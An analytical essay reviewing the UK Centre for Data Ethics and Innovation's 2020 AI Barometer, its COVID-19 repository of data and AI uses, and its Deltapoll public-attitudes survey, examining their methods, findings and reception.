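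The ranking also reflects what the panellists thought of the police. Excessive data retention made the combined top five, although the forces then using facial recognition had policies to discard unmatched faces immediately. The panellists had reason for doubt, because forces had allegedly kept custody photographs of people released without charge, despite a 2012 High Court ruling against the practice. The Metropolitan Police had also shared images with a property developer at King's Cross. The CDEI warned that its scores measured perceived rather than actual risk.

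Likelihood seems to have weighed more than impact in the combined list. Four of its five risks were also among the five most likely, but only one, biased algorithms, was among the five most harmful. "Over-policing", which the panel considered one of the most harmful risks, did not make the combined list. The term meant that predictive software would keep sending officers to communities they had unfairly targeted before.

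The panel's most useful advice was about testing. Police trials of facial recognition had no established rules comparable to those for medical trials, and some suppliers did not allow outsiders to test their software for bias. Panellists pointed to OASys, an offender assessment system introduced in 2001, as a better model. Several evaluations had shown that its calculated scores predicted outcomes better than professional judgement alone.

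### The other sectors and the common findings

Each of the other four panels produced at least one result that stood out:

- **Financial services:** The panel was much more worried about regulators being unable to understand an algorithm than about customers not knowing of it. The CDEI thought this might mean that experts trusted regulation more than consumer pressure. Many panellists worked for financial firms, and the panel did not want firms to decide alone what counted as fair.
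- **Health and social care:** False health information ranked high, as expected. The CDEI also drew attention to social care, which had much poorer data than the NHS and so might miss out on the benefits of AI.
- **Digital and social media:** This was the only sector where effects on people's behaviour were prominent, such as addictive design and political messages aimed at individuals.
- **Energy and utilities:** Experts were especially concerned about using too little AI and data, for example in cutting carbon emissions or helping people who could not afford to heat their homes. They reported that regulators did not feel they had a mandate to support disruptive innovation.

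Algorithmic bias ranked high in almost every sector, and poor explainability was another common concern. The CDEI was more surprised that the failure of consent was a high or medium risk in all five sectors. This is the risk that organisations collect new kinds of data without giving people a real say. For example, they might collect social media posts to judge whether someone will repay a loan.

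The CDEI divided the opportunities into easier and harder ones. Companies could readily use AI to improve customer service or save time on office work. The harder opportunities were fairer court decisions, a greener energy grid and fighting misinformation while respecting free speech. These promised more, but the CDEI thought they would need government support. The evidence on opportunities was weaker than the evidence on risks. Panellists scored each opportunity directly in a live vote, and they disagreed so widely that many averages were near the middle of the scale. Some opportunities were introduced that day, and not everyone was clear about what they covered.

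The report lists six types of barrier: poor data, gaps in knowledge, a shortage of skilled and diverse staff, market incentives, weak governance and lack of trust. The CDEI considered public distrust the deepest. It argued that people who distrust a technology will not use it or share their data, and that companies then avoid projects that might meet opposition. This is plausible, but the surveys did not test it, because the panels ranked only risks, not barriers. The CDEI also said that loss of trust in AI was a major concern only in certain sectors, such as health and energy.

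### The pandemic and what the lists missed

The panels did their work before COVID-19, so the CDEI added a short chapter on it. The chapter lists uses of technology such as contact-tracing apps, video calls in care homes and digital health certificates. The CDEI argued that the crisis had sped up the spread of some technologies. It expected the pandemic to worsen three risks in particular (misinformation, the dominance of large platforms and surveillance), but no panel scored these changes.

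The CDEI also wrote that AI and data-driven technology had "played a central role" in the response to the pandemic. Simon McDougall, the deputy information commissioner, who led his office's work on the pandemic, gave peers a different account that October. In the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), he described a lot of data use but no machine learning in the first six months. He thought this was unsurprising because there was little training data on a new disease. The CDEI's term "data-driven technology" covers shared spreadsheets as well as neural networks, which makes it easy to overstate how much AI was involved.

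The Barometer's three-year period, counted from publication, ended in June 2023. The first big failure came within two months of publication, in a sector the Barometer did not cover. In August 2020 an algorithm from the exams regulator Ofqual, which Taylor also chaired, marked down many A-level pupils, and the government dropped its results within days.

General-purpose language models were a larger omission. OpenAI had published its GPT-3 paper three weeks before the Barometer came out, but none of the five lists had an entry for a system that could write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. The nearest entries were bad legal advice from chatbots and customers not realising that their financial advice came from a chatbot. Both panels put these in the lowest group, less likely and less harmful than most. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in June 2023 a New York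 judge fined two lawyers who had submitted court cases that the chatbot had invented. The entry on misinformation has proved more relevant, since it covered the creation of false content at scale.

The survey method made it more likely that the risks of language models would be missed, because staff defined each risk by the use of a technology in one sector, and a general-purpose model has no single use. Nobody could add a risk once a survey had begun, and new risks that panellists raised at the workshops were not scored. A panel in early 2020 might well have ranked language models near the bottom anyway.

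### Reception

The early responses were friendly, and none examined how the ranking worked. techUK, which had contributed to the Barometer, called it "detailed and timely", said the CDEI should be applauded, and noted that the risks were ranked by impact and not by likelihood. Future Care Capital, a charity that advised on the health chapter, used it to argue that the government should step in to improve the infrastructure for social care data. In the legal press, the Society for Computers and Law's *Public distrust is the most fundamental brake on AI* (2020) led with the point about distrust and otherwise kept close to the CDEI's own summary.

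The Lords discussed the Barometer on 9 September 2020, after a question from the Bishop of Oxford, who declared that he sat on the CDEI's board. According to Hansard (2020), the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones cited the Barometer's finding on trust, said the A-level "fiasco" had done huge damage and asked whether the CDEI should now have a statutory footing. The minister, Baroness Barran, agreed that trust was vital and pointed to the new National Data Strategy, but did not answer the question about the CDEI. Lord Wallace asked what the government would do about social care. Barran replied that the sector's fragmentation was also a barrier and that the government was "focusing on this", but she made no specific commitment in response to the Barometer.

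Clement-Jones raised the Barometer again on 14 October, this time with Taylor at the House of Lords Liaison Committee. Taylor named three obstacles: uncertainty about what the public would accept, uncertainty about the rules, and the difficulty of getting good data to organisations with the right staff. He said some laws needed changing, particularly for social media, but more often the laws existed and "nobody quite knows how to apply them". At the same session, Carly Kind, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said ministers talked less about leading the world in ethical AI than they had a year earlier.

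### The second edition

The CDEI had promised to extend the Barometer to new sectors within 12 months, and Taylor had promised in the foreword to involve more people. The second edition appeared after 18 months, in December 2021, when Burch had replaced Buckley. It covered education, transport and logistics, and recruitment and workforce management. It drew on over 80 experts, fewer than the first edition, but added a survey of almost 1,000 businesses about their own use of data and AI, which the CDEI could compare with the experts' opinions.

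## The COVID-19 repository and the survey of public attitudes

The AI Barometer's panels ranked risks for the next three years. When COVID-19 arrived, the CDEI began two projects about what was already happening: a repository of uses of data and AI around the world, and a survey of public attitudes.

### How the repository worked

CDEI staff started looking for examples of AI and data-led responses to Covid-19 in March 2020. In an appeal that appears in CILT(UK)'s *CDEI to collate examples of AI and data-led innovations to Covid-19 crisis*, they asked organisations what they were using or planning to use. They also offered to connect people working on similar problems.

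The first public release came out on 21 May 2020, with the CDEI's *Surveying the landscape* (2020) as its introduction. The CDEI promised monthly updates and published four by 3 November, at intervals of two to nine weeks. On 5 August it added a special edition on local government, the CDEI's *COVID-19 repository* (2020).

Each entry described one kind of use, with examples. Staff recorded its sector and stage of development, whether it was new, and how far the UK had taken it up. They also assigned it one or more of three purposes: managing the immediate health crisis, supporting the health response and easing the effects of lockdown, or building resilience for the future. The UK take-up information was often a guess. The CDEI's *COVID-19 Repository August 2020* (2020) states that it was unclear whether British health services were using AI to diagnose COVID-19, and it marks several other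 entries "(check)".

The repository's contents changed with the pandemic. In the first release, 70% of the uses dealt directly with the health crisis, and about half adapted or combined things that already existed. The new entries in the CDEI's *June release* (2020), such as a national database of chest scans, were more about future resilience. In the CDEI's *September release* (2020), published in November during the second wave of infections, 13 of the 16 new entries concerned healthcare.

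### How Hackney Council found vulnerable residents

One entry described how Hackney Council in London used ordinary records to find residents who might need help. The council's data team finished its first analysis on 20 March 2020, three days before the government announced a lockdown. According to Hackney Council's *Covid-19 Briefing Pack* (2020), the team was looking for people at high risk from the virus, such as over-70s and disabled people living alone. It also wanted to find the people the economic damage would hit hardest, such as private tenants on low incomes.

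Different departments held the relevant records, so the team had to join them:

1. It started with the council's master list of addresses, which gives every property a unique reference number.
2. It matched the council's own records to these numbers. They included council tax, housing benefit, the electoral register, adult social care and help with bulky waste.
3. It added outside data, such as house prices, energy certificates and tenancy deposits.
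4. It put everything about a property in a single row of a table, so that staff could look for combinations.

For example, council tax records might show that only one adult lives in a flat, and social care records might show that someone there receives care. Together they suggest that a person who needs care lives alone, which neither record shows by itself.

The council counted 12,500 households as particularly vulnerable to the virus and 25,000 workers as particularly vulnerable to its economic effects, according to Hackney Citizen's *Coronavirus*. It published its method so that other councils could copy it. It later explained in the magazine The MJ that it had also used the data to help children in temporary accommodation return to school quickly and to refer residents to food banks.

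The council acknowledged that the method had weaknesses. An out-of-date record could link someone to the wrong household. The table also left out Hackney residents living in temporary accommodation outside the borough, some of whom probably needed help badly. The council later began to check how accurate its analysis was. The CDEI's account does not include the number of people who received help because of the analysis.

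### What the CDEI concluded from 118 cases

The repository had 118 use cases when the CDEI archived it in March 2021, most of them in health and social care. In the CDEI's *COVID-19 Repository & Public Attitudes*, staff drew ten themes from them:

1. Conventional data analysis was at the heart of the response, and AI was not. The Office for National Statistics, for instance, used new data sources to track self-isolation and trade.
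2. Much of the work relied on existing data. The mobile network O2 gave Imperial College anonymous data on people's movements.
3. Organisations built new data stores so that they could share information, such as the database of chest scans.
4. People shared data for the common good. More than 4 million contributed to the COVID Symptom Study.
5. Councils increasingly saw the value of data, as in Hackney.
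6. Most AI was in healthcare. A Birmingham hospital trust tried software that helps identify skin cancer, to reduce delays in detection.
7. Many organisations found new jobs for existing tools. Hospitals in Essex tested a drone for carrying medical supplies.
8. Researchers and companies measured the effects of the new rules. Newcastle University tracked pedestrians, traffic and air quality.
9. Attention was turning to future emergencies, for example through models of how the virus spreads on buses and trains.
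10. Sharing data across borders helped scientists look for vaccines and treatments. In COVID Moonshot, scientists from any country could propose designs for antiviral drugs.

These themes describe what the CDEI noticed and what people sent in, so they cannot show how common each use was. Developers had more reason to report promising projects than failures, and the CDEI deliberately looked for lesser-known cases. A national contact-tracing app and a trial of one drone each counted as one entry, and an entry could cover several users. Durham County Council also joined its records by property number, according to the Local Government Association's *Durham County Council combines datasets using the UPRN to assist vulnerable residents*.

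The fifth theme shows how the search affected the results. The CDEI's *August release* (2020) explains that the number of entries jumped that month because staff had searched for examples in local government. A rise in entries after a special search is poor evidence that councils had learned to value data, though they may well have. The CDEI had better evidence from its later interviews with council data staff, who also described confusion over the law, lack of money and difficulty hiring people with the right skills.

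The CDEI said it had "deliberately chosen" not to judge whether the uses had succeeded, because a proper evaluation would take time. *Reflecting on the use of AI and data-driven technology in the pandemic* (2021) called for research into individual cases, partly to decide which ones should end with the emergency. The decision not to judge was sensible, but the CDEI did not keep to it. Its review said that conventional analysis and data sharing "appear to have made the biggest difference" to public services, and its press release, *Trustworthy data governance will unlock innovation, research suggests*, dropped the word "appear". The repository contains no measurements that would support this comparison.

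### How much AI helped

The CDEI's finding that AI played a small part is more believable, because its method favoured the opposite result. Staff were looking for novel uses and had specifically asked for examples of AI, yet saw little sign of widespread adoption outside healthcare. The review gives no figure for how many of the 118 cases used AI, but the finding matches what the deputy information commissioner had told peers in October 2020, and both gave a lack of training data as the reason.

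Later research at the research organisation RAND supports this. Sean Mann and three colleagues systematically searched academic and other literature for uses of AI in medicine and public health during the pandemic. According to The Living Library's *Artificial Intelligence in the COVID-19 Response*, they found that adoption was growing but modest, and that evidence on most of the AI products was limited. RAND's evidence is stronger on this point because its researchers did not rely on developers to volunteer information.

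The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body, made a catalogue more like the CDEI's, which listed 93 initiatives by November 2020. In *Responsible AI in Pandemic Response*, GPAI's researchers admitted that they had favoured visible projects and those they already knew. They went further than the CDEI by scoring 84 of the initiatives for relevance and practical availability, then examining 36 in more detail. They too found that poor data held developers back, but the CDEI cited GPAI's work on this problem, so the two findings were not entirely independent.

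The Oxford screening tool CURIAL was one of the strongest examples of AI in the repository. Researchers trained it on blood tests and other routine measurements from 115,000 visits to emergency departments. It could predict within an hour of a patient's arrival whether they had COVID-19, much faster than a laboratory swab test. The CDEI reported that it was over 92% accurate in a pilot and no more likely to misclassify women, older patients or patients from ethnic minorities. The accuracy figure combines false alarms with missed infections. Hospitals also need to know how many infected patients the tool would clear, because those patients could spread the virus through a ward.

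The CDEI made one large exception to its finding, writing that AI had been "central to the discovery of new vaccines", but none of its examples shows this. DeepMind, a British AI company, had predicted the shapes of some of the virus's less-studied proteins, and other projects collected research papers or tracked vaccine candidates. The repository had a better example for treatments. BenevolentAI used its software to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The drug was in late-stage trials when the CDEI logged it, and American regulators approved it for some hospital patients in 2022.

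### The Deltapoll survey

The CDEI commissioned the polling company Deltapoll to survey over 2,000 adults online in each of six waves between June and December 2020. It combined the answers into one set of 12,113 and weighted them to represent the UK's adult population. The first wave's results, which the CDEI (2020) published in July, were almost the same as the combined ones:

| | June 2020 | All six waves |
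|---|---|---|
| Digital technology could help in the response | 73% | 72% |
| It was making the situation better | 42% | 42% |
| It was making the situation worse | 6% | 7% |
| Trusted that the right rules were in place | 43% | 43% |
| Did not trust that they were | 23% | 24% |
| Would not know where to raise concerns | 44% | 45% |

The CDEI called the survey "longitudinal", which often means that researchers question the same people each time, but here it seems to have meant only that Deltapoll repeated the questions. The CDEI counted 12,113 individuals, about six times the size of one wave, so each wave must have been a largely new sample. The survey can therefore show changes in overall opinion, but it can't track changes in individuals' views. If 200 people in every 2,000 had lost faith in technology while another 200 gained it, the total would have stayed the same.

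The sample may also not represent all UK adults. Deltapoll labelled the first wave "All GB Adults" and describes the whole project on its website as covering Britain, which would leave out Northern Ireland, but the CDEI said the survey covered every region of the UK. An online survey also misses people without internet access, who might have had different views on digital technology.

The 72% figure is weaker evidence of approval than it sounds. Deltapoll first told people that digital technology was already part of the response, then asked whether it had "the POTENTIAL to be used". Someone could easily say yes while disliking the idea. In the first wave, only 20% said it could definitely be used, while 53% said it probably could and 17% did not know.

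Better evidence of approval came from questions about three uses: wristbands that warn workers when they are too close together, personal data to guide local lockdowns, and business data to direct financial support. On average, 69% of respondents thought these could help, and 63% were relaxed about having them in their area. Older people were generally the most relaxed, although only 14% of those aged 55 and over knew where to raise a concern, compared with 39% of adults under 35.

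The CDEI saw an "opportunity gap" between what people thought technology could do and what it was doing. It added that the three uses had not spread widely despite public support. But lack of use is not always a missed opportunity. In its first repository release, the CDEI had pointed out that an employer might not need wristbands if floor markings would do. The public's main worry, chosen by 39%, was that people would not use the technology properly. Only 17% chose the technology not working.

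### Trust in the rules

The CDEI's best-known finding came from a regression, a statistical method that estimates how closely each of several factors is associated with an outcome while holding the others constant. The outcome was each respondent's answer on whether technology could help, from 1 ("could definitely not be used") to 5 ("could definitely be used"). The factors included trust in the rules, worry about COVID-19, use of social media, age, sex, income, ethnicity and education.

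Because the answers have an order, the CDEI used ordinal logistic regression. In its usual form, the model multiplies each factor by a weight and adds up the results to give a person a score, s. Thresholds divide the scale between one answer and the next. For any threshold t:

odds of an answer above the threshold = e^(s − t)

The software finds the weights and thresholds that best fit the answers people gave. If trust in the rules had a weight of 0.7, each extra step of trust would about double the odds of a more positive answer, because e^0.7 is about 2. If one person had a 67% chance of choosing one of the two most positive answers (odds of 2 to 1), an otherwise identical person who trusted the rules one step more would have an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1).

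Trust in the rules was the strongest predictor of positive answers. Men, older people, graduates, people with higher incomes and people worried about COVID-19 also tended to answer more positively. News habits and location mattered much less. The CDEI placed "unsure" in the middle of the scale, although the only such option in the first questionnaire was "don't know". This is questionable because a person with no opinion is not necessarily halfway between yes and no.

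The regression shows that trust and optimism are correlated, but not that one causes the other. People who like technology may assume that the rules are adequate. Some people may also trust institutions in general, which would make them positive on both questions, and the CDEI does not list general trust in government among its factors. The CDEI described its analysis as "controlling for all other variables", but it could control only for those it had measured. If it had interviewed the same people repeatedly, it could have checked whether trust rose before optimism did.

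An experiment can test cause more directly. Laszlo Horvath and two colleagues had about 2,300 people in the UK choose between contact-tracing apps. People preferred an app from the NHS to one from the government, and their trust in the NHS outweighed their worries about privacy, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Public attitudes to COVID-19, technology and inequality* (2021). This supports the idea that trust affects what people accept. But it concerns trust in an organisation, and people may trust the NHS without knowing anything about the rules it follows.

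The CDEI nevertheless told organisations that better governance would close the opportunity gap, and recommended its Trust Matrix, a framework from its 2020 report on data sharing in the public sector. The matrix has five parts:

- **Accountability:** people can find out who decides how to use data, and how.
- **Transparency:** organisations say where they use a technology, on what terms and with what trade-offs.
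- **Value:** they measure the benefit to people or society and publish the evidence.
- **Security:** they protect data, collect as little as possible and remove identifying details.
- **Control:** the technology helps people make better choices or become better informed.

This is reasonable advice, but the survey did not test it. People rated one broad statement about "the right rules and regulations", so the CDEI could not tell which of the five parts, if any, would increase their trust.

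### The exam algorithm and the fall in December

The survey ran during the dispute over Ofqual's A-level grading algorithm. The third wave ended on 14 August, the day after A-level results came out in England, and the government dropped the algorithm on 17 August. The fourth wave, in late September, was therefore the first to follow the whole dispute. The CDEI found no large shift in opinion, even though newspapers and news websites published 54% more articles about data and AI in the year from February 2020 than in the year before.

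Deltapoll's own account is more dramatic, though it gives no figures. Deltapoll says that only a small minority worried about biased algorithms at first, but that the issue had "exploded into the mainstream" by the end. The two accounts are compatible, because people could come to distrust algorithms that make decisions about individuals and still think digital technology useful in a pandemic. The survey's main question covered all of this technology at once, so it was a poor way to detect such a change.

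In the last wave, in December, people were 11% less likely than before to see a role for technology, and support for all three specific uses also fell. The CDEI dated the fall from November and the second lockdown, but there was no November wave, so the change could have come at any time between 22 October and mid-December, when vaccinations had also begun. The CDEI said it could not tell whether this was a brief dip or the start of a trend, and there was no seventh wave. Its blog post three days after publication still described the belief in technology's potential as consistent over the six months.

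### Reception and later use

The press mostly repeated the CDEI's summary, including its causal claim that support "depends on trust". Wray's (2021) headline, *Public support for data innovation depends on regulation, report finds*, closely follows that wording. UKAuthority's *Public backs data driven tech in pandemic response* was more careful and noted that people were reserving judgement on whether technology was helping.

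Two law firms misread the results. CMS suggested in *The role of Data & AI in the fight against COVID-19* that the link between trust and support might partly explain why AI had played such a small role. The survey could not show that, because it included no question about why hospitals or companies had chosen not to use AI. The Australian firm Gilbert + Tobin wrote in *Battle against COVID AI was MIA* that 42% thought technology's potential was not being fully realised, but 42% was the share who thought technology was making things better.

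There is little sign that others built on the repository. A footnote in Big Innovation Centre's *AI in public health June 2021* (2021) cited the repository's finding on the importance of data sharing. When The Future Society (2021), a research group, made a new list of 66 AI systems for pandemics, it started from GPAI's catalogue and did not cite the CDEI's repository. The CDEI did the most direct follow-up itself, using the council examples in *Local government use of data during the pandemic* to ask whether the progress would last.

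The survey had a clearer successor, a regular survey of attitudes to data and AI that the CDEI began in December 2021 and introduced in *Monitoring how public attitudes towards data and AI vary over time* (2022). The CDEI questioned 4,000 people online and another 200 who had no internet access, the group that the pandemic survey had missed. The first report, *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey* (2022), included a section on the effects of COVID-19. The report on the second wave, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, still described low public trust as a barrier to innovation, for example because people might refuse to share their data and so leave gaps in it.
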